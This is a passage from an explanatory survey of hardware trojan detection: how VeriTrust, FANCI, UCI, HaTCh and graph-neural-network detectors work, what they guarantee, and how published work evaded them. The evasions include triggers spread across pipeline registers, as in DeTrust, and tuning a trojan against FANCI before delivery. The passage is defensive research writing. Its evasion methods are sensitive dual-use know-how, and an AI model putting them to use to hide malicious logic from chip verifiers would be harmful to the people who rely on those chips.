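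2. It has design software simplify the function again, with the freed rows available, and looks for inputs that are no longer there. This finds most redundant inputs but not all, since such software uses shortcuts. Exact simplification is NP-complete, as Hu and colleagues note, which means that no known method is fast in every case.
3. It takes each input in the unactivated terms and checks every input pattern to see whether changing that input could change the output. This finds every redundant input, but it is slower than the other two procedures.

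If any of the three procedures finds a redundant input, the checker reports the signal as suspicious and moves on to the next one. It clears a signal only after all three find none, so it does most of its computation on harmless signals.

### Results on 33 trojans

Zhang and colleagues evaluated VeriTrust on the same 33 trojans as UCI. Of these, 28 were based on Trust-Hub benchmarks, and the rest came from earlier papers or adapted their designs. Eight had triggers that counted events such as instructions, and the other 25 had triggers that responded to a particular pattern of data, instructions or internal values. The original host circuits did not come with the verification tests that both methods need, so the team moved the trojans into a design that contained the OpenRISC processor and peripherals such as a serial port and a USB controller. They then ran the 17 test cases supplied with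 that design.

VeriTrust detected all 33 trojans and UCI detected 19. A trojan counted as detected if any part of its trigger or payload appeared on the list of suspects. VeriTrust's list started much shorter because it contained individual signals rather than pairs, but it shrank more slowly. UCI drops a pair the first time its two signals differ, whereas VeriTrust clears a signal only after many terms have been activated. After all 17 test cases, VeriTrust's list was still shorter, though of the same order of magnitude. UCI took longer to run on the netlists because it had so many pairs to trace. Zhang and colleagues again reported perfect detection in the paper's 2015 journal version.

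This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 33 trojans had dedicated trigger inputs and the lemmas already implied that VeriTrust would flag them. The experiment mainly shows that the software works as intended with acceptable overhead. Sixteen of the trojans were designed to evade UCI, but none was designed to evade VeriTrust. Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2016), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design*, add that most Trust-Hub trojans are of the simplest type, with a single wire connecting the trigger to the payload. They consider it unclear what VeriTrust can guarantee for trojans outside that collection.

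### How far the guarantee reaches

The 2013 paper states that VeriTrust "guarantees to detect parasite-based HTs" (hardware trojans). A year later, Zhang and colleagues listed VeriTrust's false negatives as "unknown" in a *DeTrust* table comparing detection methods. The guarantee follows from the lemmas, but holds only under their assumptions.

VeriTrust still works when tests are incomplete, but it produces false positives. If the tests of the 16-row circuit never set d1 and d2 to 1 together, the output would always be 0 and all four inputs would look redundant. Adding the missing combination with the trigger off would show that d1 and d2 are not redundant. Any input that never changes during testing looks redundant, and in a processor this can include legitimate inputs for errors or rarely used modes.

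VeriTrust's guarantee covers only parasite-based trojans, so it excludes a bug-based trojan that misbehaves on a single value of an ordinary 64-bit input. VeriTrust will not flag any of the 64 bits once the tests show that the normal function uses them. Zhang and colleagues consider the threat from bug-based trojans small, because attackers do not control the tests and such trojans survive only if verification is incomplete. That is reasonable for an obvious bug such as an inverted signal, but verification of a 64-bit input is always incomplete.

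VeriTrust also misses trojans that are always on and leave the circuit's logic unchanged, such as extra inverters that slow down a path. Zhang and colleagues expect that the software used in later design stages may remove such changes.

VeriTrust also assumes that the tests reveal any trojan that goes off. In the 16-row circuit, a test that set all four inputs to 1 would switch the trigger on and still get the correct output. The tracer would record t1 AND t2 AND d2 as activated, and VeriTrust would miss the trojan. A row-by-row record would still have exposed t1 and t2, because the tests would still not have reached the one harmful row. The memory saving therefore makes VeriTrust depend more on this assumption. A chance test is very unlikely to set off a realistic trigger, but Haider and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a trojan whose output is usually correct while it is on.

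Gaps in the specification cause a similar problem. If someone tested an RSA circuit with an even key, the specification would give no correct output to compare with the result, but VeriTrust would still treat the rows the test reached as clean.

VeriTrust analyzes one block of combinational logic at a time and treats the output of every register as a new input. This is enough to detect common sequential triggers. For example, a counter usually switches on a dedicated wire when it reaches its target, and that wire is a redundant input to the block containing the payload, no matter how long the counter took. But a register can also store a mixture of normal and trigger information. Normal operation needs such a register, so VeriTrust does not flag it. *DeTrust* describes trojans that exploit this gap, and *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* lists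 more complex sequential triggers among those that VeriTrust cannot detect.

VeriTrust could analyze several blocks together by treating the registers between them as plain wires. Zhang and colleagues considered this in *DeTrust* but found that the number of terms grows exponentially with the amount of sequential logic. In the worst case, the work is equivalent to checking every state of the circuit. False positives would also increase, because the tests would reach a smaller share of the much larger truth tables.

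## How does FANCI measure an input's influence without running tests?

Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan of Columbia University published FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-unused Circuit Identification) in 2013. FANCI works from the netlist alone, whereas UCI and VeriTrust depend on the team's tests. It calculates how often each input would change an output if all the inputs were random. The inputs of a well-hidden trigger should score very low, because a trigger that often changed the output would soon show up in testing.

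### Control value

The control value of an input on a wire is the fraction of settings of the other inputs for which flipping that input changes the wire. If a wire f depends on n inputs, x1 to xn, there are 2^(n − 1) ways to set all of them except xi, and

control value of xi on f = (settings for which flipping xi changes f) / 2^(n − 1)

Control values range from 0, for an input that never affects the output, to 1, for an input that always does. Each input of a two-input AND gate has a value of 0.5, because flipping it changes the output only when the other input is 1.

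Mathematicians call the same quantity the influence of a variable. In *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (1988), Kahn, Kalai and Linial define a variable's influence on a function f as the probability that the value of f remains undetermined when all the other variables are set at random. They credit the definition to earlier work by Ben-Or and Linial. The lecture notes *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025) apply this to bribing voters. If f turns n random votes into a result, a voter's influence is the probability that changing that one vote changes the result. In the doctoral thesis *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (2014), which describes FANCI at length, Waksman says that the idea of control value came from how engineers design hardware, but notes closely related ideas in mathematics and fault simulation.

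The circuit f = (d1 AND d2) OR (t1 AND t2 AND d2) has four inputs, so its truth table has 16 rows. For each input, the other three have eight possible settings.

| Input | Flipping it changes f when | Settings | Control value |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | t2 = 1, d1 = 0 and d2 = 1 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| t2 | t1 = 1, d1 = 0 and d2 = 1 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| d1 | d2 = 1, and t1 and t2 are not both 1 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
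| d2 | d1 = 1, or t1 = t2 = 1 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |

Zhang and colleagues give the same four values in *DeTrust*, with a mean of 0.3125. The trigger inputs have the lowest value, 0.125, but this is not unusual, because every input of an ordinary four-input AND gate has that value too.

Waksman's example of a harmless circuit is a 4-to-1 multiplexer, which has four data inputs and two selection inputs that select one of them. A data input affects the output only when it is selected, which happens in a quarter of the selection settings, so each data input has a control value of 0.25. Flipping a selection input switches from one data input to another, which changes the output only if the two carry different values. They differ half the time, so each selection input has a control value of 0.5.

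The mean for the multiplexer is 1/3, barely above the mean for the trojan. Any cut-off between the two would also flag a three-input AND gate, whose inputs each have a value of 0.25. FANCI can't single out the 16-row circuit because the circuit is so small that its trigger isn't rare.

### From one wire to the whole design

Before the analysis, the program splits wires that carry several bits into single bits, and compound gates into basic ones. Then it does the following:

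1. It takes one module of the design at a time and visits every wire that a gate drives, including wires deep inside the module.
2. It traces back from the wire through all the gates that feed it. This gives the function that the wire computes and a list of the inputs it depends on.
3. It estimates the control value of each of those inputs on the wire.
4. It combines the control values into a single score and flags the wire if the score is below a cut-off.

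The third step has to be an estimate, because an exact count would take too long. For a wire with 40 inputs, an exact count for just one input would cover about 550 billion settings of the other 39. FANCI normally picks 2^15, or 32,768, of these settings at random. For each setting, it computes the wire's value with the input at 0 and again with the input at 1, which gives a pair of rows in the truth table. If the wire's value differs within m of the pairs, the estimated control value is m/32,768.

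A sample of 32,768 random settings is accurate enough for this purpose. If the true control value is 0.25, the estimate will usually be within 0.005 of it. If it is 0.001, 33 pairs will differ, give or take six or so. If it is 2^-63, almost certainly no pair will differ and the estimate will be 0. The sample has then missed the trigger, as a verification test would have, but FANCI only has to detect that the input made no difference in any of the sampled settings.

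The settings must be random because the attacker may know how FANCI works. Suppose the program always used the first 32,768 settings in counting order. Only 15 of the other inputs would change, and the rest would stay at 0. An attacker who knew this could make the trigger inputs affect a wire in just those settings. The trigger inputs' estimated control values would then be high even though their true values were tiny. Waksman argues that choosing the settings in any way other than uniformly at random would help the attacker.

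Sampling more settings brings the estimate closer to the true control value, which depends only on the circuit. FANCI therefore has no equivalent of the UCI paradox, in which an extra test can stop UCI from flagging a malicious pair. Too small a sample mainly causes false positives. With 100 settings, for instance, an input with a control value of 0.01 has a 37% chance of appearing to have no effect. When Waksman varied the sample size on one benchmark, the results improved at first and then levelled off.

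### Why internal wires must be checked

Now suppose that the trigger of the 16-row circuit is a match on 64 bits instead of two. The output is

f = (d1 AND d2) OR (T AND d2)

where the wire T is 1 only when all 64 trigger bits have the right values. The output now has 66 inputs. A trigger bit affects it only if the other 63 bits match, d1 = 0 and d2 = 1, which gives a control value of 2^-65. But d1 and d2 hardly notice the trojan, and each has a control value of almost exactly 0.5. The mean is therefore

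(0.5 + 0.5 + 64 × 2^-65) / 66 ≈ 1/66 ≈ 0.015

With a cut-off of 0.001, FANCI doesn't flag f, because the two ordinary inputs raise the mean to 15 times the cut-off despite the low influence of the other 64.

T depends only on the 64 trigger bits. Each bit matters only when the other 63 match, so all 64 control values are 2^-63, and so is their mean. FANCI flags T under any sensible cut-off. If the attacker builds T as a balanced tree of two-input AND gates, a wire that combines k of the bits gives each a control value of 2^-(k − 1), which is below 0.001 once k reaches 11. Six other wires in the tree are therefore also suspicious, namely the four that combine 16 bits and the two that combine 32.

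A program that measured only how a module's inputs affect its outputs could miss all of this. Outside teams had built trojans to defeat FANCI, and a 66-input AND gate exposed one of them. After that, Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, counted checking internal wires among FANCI's main contributions.

Waksman prefers to trace through a register as if it were a plain wire, so that an attacker gains nothing by placing one in the middle of a trigger. But a register's output often feeds back into the logic that sets the register, so the tracing would loop. The 2013 prototype therefore mostly stopped at registers and treated their outputs as new inputs.

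Simple triggers are still easy to detect. Suppose t1 and t2 in the 16-row circuit are registers, each holding the result of a 32-bit match. Then f has the four unremarkable control values from the table, but on the two wires that carry the match results into the registers, each input bit has a control value of 2^-31. A counter that sets off a trojan after 2^40 clock cycles is no harder to find. The wire that signals the final count is 1 for only one of the 2^40 values, and FANCI can work that out without simulating all those cycles.

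### Scoring a wire

Waksman tried four ways of using a wire's control values to decide whether to flag it. The first uses the median and the second uses the mean. The third, "both", flags a wire only if its median and mean are both low. The fourth, triviality, is the fraction of truth-table rows in which the wire is 1, so a value close to 0 or 1 means the wire is nearly constant. Waksman also describes triviality as a weighted average of control values, but the program counts how often the output is 1 in the sampled rows.

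The scores can disagree, as the examples show. The malicious multiplexer in the table below is another of Waksman's circuits, an ordinary 4-to-1 multiplexer with a 64-bit trigger added.

| Wire | Inputs | Median | Mean | Triviality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the 16-row circuit | 4 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Output of a plain multiplexer | 6 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Output of the malicious multiplexer | 70 | about 2^-63 | 0.029 | 0.5 |
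| f with a 64-bit trigger | 66 | 2^-65 | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| T, which recognises that trigger | 64 | 2^-63 | 2^-63 | 2^-64 |

With a cut-off of 0.001, all four scores flag T, but only the median flags the outputs of the two circuits with 64-bit triggers. The mean could hardly flag them. Kahn and colleagues note that if a function is 1 for exactly half of its input settings, the average influence of its n variables is at least 1/n. The mean for such a wire with fewer than 1,000 inputs therefore can't be below 0.001, whatever an attacker has attached to it. The mean works best on wires that only recognise the trigger.

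Waksman's accounts differ on which scores detect the trigger and which detect the payload. In the thesis, the mean and median mostly detect the payload, while triviality mostly detects the trigger. In the contest paper, the mean detects the trigger and triviality detects the payload. The thesis seems right about triviality, since a trigger wire is almost always 0, while a wire that carries a payload usually has other functions too. The examples support the contest paper on the mean, although a payload wire with few ordinary inputs would also have a low mean.

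The user chooses the cut-off, trading false positives against missed trojans. Waksman looks for outliers. In a typical module of a trojan-free processor, the triviality values cluster around 0.5 and 0.25, and none is below 0.01. A 64-bit trigger's value is smaller than 0.01 by a factor of more than 10^17, so almost any cut-off in between would work. The choice is difficult only when a trojan's wires score about as high as harmless ones.

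### Circuits that evade UCI

Sturton and colleagues defeated UCI with circuits in which no two connected signals stay equal throughout the tests, but FANCI does not rely on signals being equal. Waksman gives a small example with two ordinary inputs and two trigger inputs, which computes an AND until both trigger inputs are 1. Each trigger input has a control value of 0.25, so FANCI would also pass this circuit. But to survive testing, the attacker has to make the trigger much rarer. If the trigger is a 64-bit match, each bit's control value on the output falls to 2^-64. Rearranging the gates does not change that value, because it depends only on the output's truth table.

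Waksman also proves that if a wire with n inputs is 1 in a fraction ε of its 2^n truth-table rows, at least one input has a control value of at most 2ε. Flipping an input groups the rows into 2^(n − 1) pairs, and the wire changes within a pair only if exactly one of the two rows contains a 1. At most ε × 2^n pairs can meet this condition, so the control value is at most 2ε. The argument holds for every input, so the mean and median can't exceed 2ε either. With a cut-off of 0.001, FANCI should flag any wire that is 1 in fewer than one in 2,000 rows, apart from sampling errors close to the limit.

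The proof assumes that the trigger has its own wire and that the logic is combinational. It also measures rarity over random inputs, but the inputs to a block inside a working chip are far from random. A combination that makes up a quarter of the truth table may never occur in operation if it depends on a register that is almost always 0.

FANCI also avoids one of UCI's false positives. Two inverters in a row pass a signal on unchanged, so UCI flags them as logic that a wire could replace. FANCI doesn't flag them because the pair's input has a control value of 1, the highest possible, on its output.

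### Results on benchmarks and on a clean processor

Waksman ran FANCI once on each of 18 Trust-Hub benchmarks, with 2^15 row pairs for each control value. Eleven were versions of RS232, a small serial-port controller, and the other seven were built on three larger circuits, s15850, s35932 and s38417. Each of the four scores flagged at least one wire of every trojan, and Waksman found at least one trigger wire and one payload wire in each trojan.

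About 8% of the wires in the RS232 designs were false positives, compared with less than 1% in the others. The median produced slightly more false positives than the other scores, and triviality slightly fewer. According to Waksman, the number of false positives hardly grew with the size of the design, which is why the percentage was lower in larger designs. Xiao and colleagues counted an average of 215 gates in seven of the RS232 netlists. If each gate drives one wire, 8% is about 17 wires, which an engineer could inspect quickly.

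The 18 benchmarks use only four host circuits, so the false positive rates describe only four designs. Xiao and colleagues compared the variants of each host in a largely overlapping set of netlists and found that 46,626 of 46,628 harmless gates had a counterpart with the same name in another variant. The detection results have a different weakness. All 18 benchmarks belong to a group of netlists whose triggers Krieg tried to activate with a SAT solver, a program that searches for inputs satisfying a logical condition. The solver found no activating input for almost all the triggers he tried. The input of a trigger that can never fire may have a control value of exactly 0, which would make the trojan unusually easy for FANCI to find. The three benchmarks that passed all of Krieg's tests are not among the 18.

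Waksman tested FANCI on a larger design without a trojan, a processor core generated by a program called FabScalar. The core had 56 modules averaging about 1,900 wires each, and FANCI raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but the experiment was incomplete. Waksman tried only the mean and triviality, leaving out the median, which had given the most false positives on Trust-Hub. The full analysis also covered only 54 of the modules. The two largest would have taken an estimated 3,000 to 10,000 hours on one laptop core, and the largest contains over 39,000 wires, more than a third of the total.

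Most designs took between a few minutes and an hour. Waksman describes the run time as roughly proportional to the number of gates, but it must also depend on how many inputs feed each wire. A wire with 66 inputs requires 66 × 32,768 row pairs, or about 4.3 million evaluations of its function. Large blocks of purely combinational logic are therefore slow to analyze, because a wire in them can depend on many inputs, and this is probably why the two unfinished modules were slow. Since FANCI can analyze each wire separately, a cluster of computers could share the work.

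### Harmless logic that looks like a trigger

Some legitimate circuits have to respond to a single rare value. For example, a processor's division unit raises an exception when the divisor is 0. If the divisor has 32 bits, the wire that detects this is 1 for one value in about four billion, and each bit has a control value of 2^-31. The detection circuit in a trojan triggered by one secret 32-bit value differs only in which bits pass through an inverter, so it has the same control values and FANCI can't tell the two apart.

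Counters cause similar false positives. The top bit of a 32-bit counter changes only when all 31 lower bits are 1, so each lower bit has a control value of 2^-30 on the top bit's next value. The top bit itself has a control value of 1, which raises the mean to about 1/32. The median flags this wire, but the mean and triviality don't. But if the design has a separate wire for "all lower bits are 1", every score flags that wire. A performance counter that reports an overflow after 2^32 events is even designed to act like a trojan, in that it does nothing for a long time and then acts.

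Waksman's third example is content-addressable memory, in which each cell compares a search value with its own contents. With 32-bit values, every cell contains a comparator whose inputs have tiny control values. Waksman writes in one part of the thesis that FANCI will flag these as a group of identical wires that an engineer can easily recognise, and in another that they cause no false positives because identical wires are not outliers. These statements can't both be true of the same cut-off. A fixed cut-off flags all the comparators, while a rule that flags only wires unlike their neighbours may pass them.

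The FabScalar core must have contained little logic of this kind in the modules that FANCI finished, or the cut-off must have been low enough to let it through. Commercial processors have many exceptions and counters, and Waksman expects experienced designers to identify them quickly. If an attacker added a circuit that reacts when a program divides by seven, FANCI would probably flag it together with the divide-by-zero circuit, but only the divide-by-zero circuit has an obvious reason to exist. Quick identification is plausible for a documented exception, but less certain for a block that the supplier both designed and documented.

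### Limits that FANCI's designers named

FANCI detects stealthy logic, so it misses trojans that are active often. Ordinary testing is meant to catch these, and the two methods complement each other well for simple combinational triggers. With a cut-off of 0.001, a wire that checks for a specific pattern of ten bits or fewer can escape FANCI. But random inputs match a ten-bit pattern once in 1,024 tries on average, so a modest number of random tests would activate the trojan. This works only if the tests check the right things, and Waksman warns that teams may pay too little attention to signals such as the reset and the clock, which an attacker can also use as triggers.

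An attacker could instead add thousands of harmless circuits that look like triggers to hide the real one. FANCI would flag them all, and inspecting them could take far too long. Waksman replies that the extra circuitry would take up a lot of space and that anyone reading the code would notice so many exception handlers with no purpose. So FANCI still relies on someone reading the code, if only to notice that the design as a whole makes no sense.

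Zhang and colleagues observe that not needing tests also helps attackers, who can run FANCI on a trojan before delivering it and keep changing the design until nothing stands out. With UCI or VeriTrust, an attacker would have to guess which tests the defenders will use.

FANCI's most important limit turned out to involve registers. FANCI mostly analyzes the logic between registers, so it depends on some part of that logic to recognise the trigger. Waksman and colleagues call a design a "pathological pipeline" if it has so many registers that each stretch of logic between them is very short. No single stretch then has to recognise a rare combination, so every control value can be high. They thought such a circuit would look contrived to any experienced engineer. The following year, *DeTrust* spread its triggers over several stages in a similar way.

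## How were FANCI and VeriTrust evaded, and have later detectors recovered?

By the end of 2014, researchers had built trojans that neither FANCI nor VeriTrust could find. Later detectors have only partly solved this problem. They do well on trojans that fit a stated definition and on designs that come with a trusted description, but poorly on trojans unlike those the detectors' developers studied.

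### The 2013 contest

FANCI was first tested against hostile designers at the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge, which Waksman and colleagues described the following year. Red teams from research groups on several continents hid backdoors in hardware designs, and a blue team from Columbia University, where FANCI originated, had to find them.

Each submission contained exactly one backdoor, and the red teams could hide it in a design of their own that the blue team had never seen. The original rules asked for a single module of at most 10,000 gates, with source code and documentation. The organizers made many exceptions, accepting larger designs, designs without source code or a specification, and backdoors that used the clock or reset signal in unusual ways. But they required the whole attack to be digital logic in the design, so a trigger could not depend on temperature or other physical conditions.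 Red teams scored only for backdoors that the blue team missed, earning one point for a backdoor that acted frequently and five for one that even high-quality testing would not detect.

The blue team had roughly three days for all the submissions and spent about an hour per design reviewing FANCI's results by hand. Some of the larger modules would have taken more than three days of computing, so the team analyzed them only in part.

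FANCI caught every stealthy backdoor but only a few of the frequently active ones. The team from the University of Central Florida entered one stealthy backdoor, which FANCI found, and two frequently active ones, which it missed. FANCI's designers had always left active trojans to ordinary testing, so these misses did not contradict their theory, but they showed that a defender who relies on FANCI alone is vulnerable to fairly crude attacks.

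Heavily pipelined designs caused a different problem, because their registers split the logic into stretches too short to implement a rare trigger on their own. A University of Connecticut team submitted a backdoor of this type, and the blue team took a long time to find it. The University of Texas at Tyler combined heavy pipelining with a trigger that fired often. The netlist looked wrong at first glance, but FANCI did not easily detect the backdoor, and it was hard to work out what the payload did.

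The perfect score on stealthy backdoors therefore depends partly on how the entries are classified. Waksman and colleagues describe the Texas design as a cross between a frequently active backdoor and a "pathological pipeline", so the difficulty it caused does not count against that score. They concluded that the contest had exposed a deficiency in the FANCI program, which mostly stopped its analysis at registers, but none in the algorithm.

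### Triggers spread over time

In *DeTrust*, published later in 2014, Zhang and colleagues showed that stopping at registers was a serious weakness in both FANCI and VeriTrust. Both tools rely on a trojan looking odd inside at least one block of combinational logic, where an input either rarely affects the output or isn't needed for normal operation.

A trigger spread over several clock cycles breaks this assumption, because the whole circuit responds to a very rare event although no single block does. Each block does only a small part of the recognition, so its inputs have ordinary control values and FANCI does not flag them. VeriTrust looks for inputs that only the trojan uses, but registers that also serve the normal function can hold the information about the trigger.

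Zhang and colleagues tested FANCI on five circuits, each containing one such trojan, using the same sample size as FANCI's designers. The trojans' wires scored around 0.1, about a hundred times the suggested cut-off of 0.001, so FANCI flagged none of them. Zhang and colleagues then raised the cut-off until FANCI just caught each trojan, and counted how many harmless wires it also flagged.

| Circuit | Gates | Harmless wires flagged |
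|---|---|---|
| s15850 | 10,369 | 34.8% |
| s38417 | 24,370 | 34.2% |
| s38584 | 21,066 | 30.8% |
| wb_conmax | 75,352 | 40.1% |
| OpenRISC | 143,172 | 44.1% |

FANCI had found the Trust-Hub trojans in the same host circuits, s15850 and s38417, with a false positive rate below 1%. Only the trojans had changed. The tool is of little use to an engineer who has to inspect a third of a design.

A second experiment covered the methods that rely on tests. Zhang and colleagues moved ten published trojans, seven from Trust-Hub and three from earlier papers, into the OpenRISC design and rebuilt their triggers. They consulted five of the design's 17 test cases while building the trojans and kept the other 12 for the evaluation. Those 12 tests triggered none of the trojans, and neither UCI nor VeriTrust flagged any part of them. In 2013, VeriTrust had caught all 33 trojans in an experiment with the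 same processor and tests.

Both methods flagged some of the ten trojans when fewer than four tests had run, but they also flagged many more harmless signals. Further testing cleared the trojans along with the harmless logic, so VeriTrust is subject to UCI's paradox too. It had seemed immune because a test must trigger the trojan to clear an input that only the trojan uses, but if no block has such an input, ordinary tests can clear everything.

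Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the ten trojans to resist testing, UCI and VeriTrust, but give no FANCI scores for them, so the experiments do not show that all ten would defeat every tool. Zhang and colleagues also describe a trojan in OpenRISC that gives an ordinary program the operating system's powers, and that one evaded both FANCI and VeriTrust.

### Why the two results differ

FANCI caught every stealthy backdoor in the contest but missed all five of these trojans, partly because the experiments measured different things. In the contest, a person who knew FANCI well spent an hour examining its output and could treat a strange-looking design as a clue. Zhang and colleagues measured only whether the trojan's scores fell below a cut-off. A reviewer might have noticed something that the scores did not show, but that would be much harder in OpenRISC, where the trojan made up about one gate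 in 780, than in a contest entry of 10,000 gates.

The attacks also differed in thoroughness. A team from New York University Abu Dhabi built a backdoor from several small state machines, but the blue team found it because the combinational logic controlling them still looked suspicious. Zhang and colleagues worked out how to remove such clues throughout a trigger. Several capable teams failed to do this in one competition, which is reassuring about casual attackers. But one published evasion that works matters more than many failed attempts, because later attackers can learn from it.

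The two papers largely agree on the cause. Waksman and colleagues had already named heavy pipelining as one of the two best ways to attack FANCI, and they wanted the program to treat registers as plain wires.

### Looking across registers

Zhang and colleagues considered the same repair. An analyst can copy the combinational logic once for each clock cycle and connect the copies directly, so that events several cycles apart become inputs to one large function. This makes the rare condition visible again. In one of their examples, each trigger input has a control value of about 2^-63 on the output of the combined circuit, so FANCI would flag the output immediately. VeriTrust would find the trigger inputs redundant for the same reason.

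But the defender doesn't know how many cycles the trigger covers, so has to try one, two, three and so on, and each extra cycle brings in more inputs. If every register depends on ten others, a function that covers two cycles can depend on 100 values, and one that covers three can depend on 1,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the exponential growth of the truth table. That growth is an obstacle for VeriTrust, but less of one for FANCI, which samples a fixed number of rows. FANCI's difficulty is that it must repeat the sampling for every input of every wire, and each cycle adds another copy of the logic to work through. Even when it stopped at registers, FANCI needed thousands of hours for two modules of a processor.

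False positives increase too, and faster computers would not reduce them. Suppose a harmless signal passes through ten stages, each of which passes on a change half the time. A change at the start then reaches the end about once in 1,024 tries, which gives the signal a control value just under the 0.001 cut-off. With 20 stages, it reaches the end about once in a million tries. Real circuits are less regular, but long paths through a processor will tend to look like triggers. VeriTrust would also flag more harmless inputs.

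As a practical compromise, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the defender choose a critical component, such as an encryption module, trace which circuits can affect it, and run the extended tools only on those circuits. They add that deciding which parts are critical is an open problem, and that a trojan might hide at the boundary between two parts.

### HaTCh: defining the class first

Haider and colleagues argued in 2016 that these defeats all happened because the designers of detectors assumed that trojans would resemble the public benchmarks. Their own detector, HaTCh (Hardware Trojan Catcher), starts instead from a definition of the trojans it should catch. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection* (Haider, Jin and colleagues, 2014) defines a very large class of trojans and proves that HaTCh has a negligible chance of missing any member of it.

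Lecture slides by van Dijk, Haider and colleagues (2017), titled *HaTCh*, describe the class with three numbers:

- d is the number of wires that one has to watch together to recognize the trigger.
- t is the largest number of clock cycles between the trigger and its effect on the output.
- α is the largest probability that the output still looks normal after the trigger has occurred.

The 16-row circuit computes f = (d1 AND d2) OR (t1 AND t2 AND d2). Its trigger is t1 = t2 = 1, so d is 2. The circuit has no registers, so t is 0. The output is correct in three of the four rows where the trigger is on, so α is 3/4 if d1 and d2 are random.

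In its learning phase, HaTCh runs tests on the circuit and compares the outputs with those of a trusted simulator. If an output is wrong, it rejects the design. Otherwise, it lists every combination of values on up to d wires that never occurred during the tests. In its tagging phase, it adds circuitry that raises an exception if one of the listed combinations appears while the chip is in use. BlueChip also postponed the final decision until the chip was running, but it watched pairs of signals rather than combinations of values.

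The guarantee comes from repeating the learning phase. In any one run, there are three possibilities:

1. The trigger never occurs, so it stays on the list.
2. The trigger occurs and the output is wrong, so HaTCh rejects the design.
3. The trigger occurs but the output looks normal, so HaTCh wrongly takes the trigger off the list.

The third outcome has a probability of at most α. HaTCh makes k independent lists and watches for everything on any of them, so it misses the trojan only if the third outcome occurs in all k runs, which has a probability of at most α^k. With α = 3/4, 49 lists reduce that probability to less than one in a million. If a triggered trojan looked normal 99.9% of the time, HaTCh would need nearly 14,000 lists to reach the same bound.

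This approach deals with two weaknesses of VeriTrust. A trojan that usually gives the correct output while it is on can evade VeriTrust's tracer, but here it only increases the number of runs needed. This approach can also detect a trigger spread over several blocks, as long as some combination of at most d wires reveals it. Van Dijk and colleagues report that HaTCh detected the trojans from *DeTrust* and the Trust-Hub trojans they tried.

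The number of harmless wires left on the list varied greatly between circuits. For s35932 with one of its trojans, the list shrank from 5,860 wires to one after 100 test patterns. For s38417, it started at about 5,500 wires and still had more than 1,200 after 200,000 patterns. Because the chip monitors the listed wires itself, the harmless ones require extra circuitry instead of an engineer's time.

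The amount of computation HaTCh needs depends mainly on d. For a circuit with n wires, van Dijk and colleagues give a bound that grows as (2n²)^d. With 10,000 wires, that is 2 × 10^8 for d = 1, which is manageable, and 4 × 10^16 for d = 2, which is too much for ordinary computers. The benchmark trojans all have d = 1. The slides also present a family of trojans in which d grows with the size of the trojan, so no fixed d covers the whole family.

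Van Dijk and colleagues calculate that HaTCh needs far less computation for large triggers than versions of VeriTrust and FANCI extended across registers. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because neither HaTCh nor VeriTrust could feasibly check a trigger with 256 inputs made of two-input gates. The paper's formula gives a complexity of around 3 × 10^51 for HaTCh and about 10^77 for VeriTrust. The comparison is also based on FANCI computing a complete truth table, although the actual program samples it.

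HaTCh's error rates also depend on statistical assumptions. One is that the circuit's states are equally likely at any time, which isn't true of a design with a slow counter. Another is that the tests closely resemble real use. If they don't, ordinary operation will produce combinations that the tests never did, and the chip will raise false alarms. The class excludes trojans that leak information through power use or radio emissions, and designs with random behavior. Still, HaTCh's designers state what it covers, as Sturton's group had recommended, so a buyer can at least ask whether the likely attacks fall inside the class.

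### Detectors that learn from examples

Most recent detectors learn to recognize trojans from labeled examples rather than relying on a definition, often with a graph neural network. The network treats a circuit as a graph, with gates as points and wires as connections. Each gate starts with a few numbers that describe it, such as its type and how many wires enter and leave it. In every layer, the network combines each gate's numbers with those of its neighbors. After the last layer, it classifies each gate, or the whole circuit, as normal or malicious.

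These detectors score very well on the public benchmarks. Bhunia, Kule and Rahaman (2026) report in *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* that their detector found an average of 99.59% of the trojan gates in 21 Trust-Hub circuits and correctly passed 99.98% of the normal ones. They trained on 70% of the data and set aside 15% for testing, but their counts include every gate in all 21 circuits, so much of what they counted was apparently training data. Their results table is also inconsistent in places. For one circuit, it lists nine trojan gates and no misses, but a detection rate of 77.8%.

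Even with a clean split, results on Trust-Hub would be weak evidence of how well a detector works on new designs. Xiao and colleagues' classifier scored roughly half as high when they held back every version of a host circuit from training.

Popryho and colleagues ran a harder test in 2025. They trained three detectors on Trust-Hub and applied them to seven much larger designs, with between 30,000 and 1.78 million nodes, that contained trojan-like patterns of unfamiliar types. HW2VEC could not process the four largest designs. On the smallest, it detected the presence of rarely active logic but misidentified its location, and on the next it did no better than chance on the rarest 1% of the circuit. Netwise and NetVGE could process the large designs and highlighted some of the right regions, but neither located the exact trigger. NetVGE did best, with an accuracy of 49% to 70%.

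This failure is more credible because Popryho and colleagues had designed NetVGE themselves. But they chose where to place the patterns partly based on how hard they expected detection to be, and the payloads were harmless stand-ins. The results therefore describe difficult cases rather than typical trojans, though a competent attacker would also look for difficult cases.

Popryho and colleagues think more training data would not be enough. A detector has to connect a rare trigger to a payload that may be many gates away, but following such long paths takes too much memory in a large design. The usual remedy is to divide the design into pieces, which can separate the trigger from its payload. Following longer paths also does not improve results on the benchmarks. *TROJAN-GUARD* (2025) compares networks of different depths and reports the best results for one with only two layers, which found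 92.3% of trojans with 98.66% precision. Such a network combines information from points at most two connections apart. That may be enough for compact, hand-made trojans, but *DeTrust* had shown a decade earlier that a trigger need not be compact.

Retraining on new trojans helps to some extent. In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved a graph-based detector so that it caught 60% of their hardest new trojans, up from none. However, up to 68.75% of their trojans evaded modern graph-based detectors.

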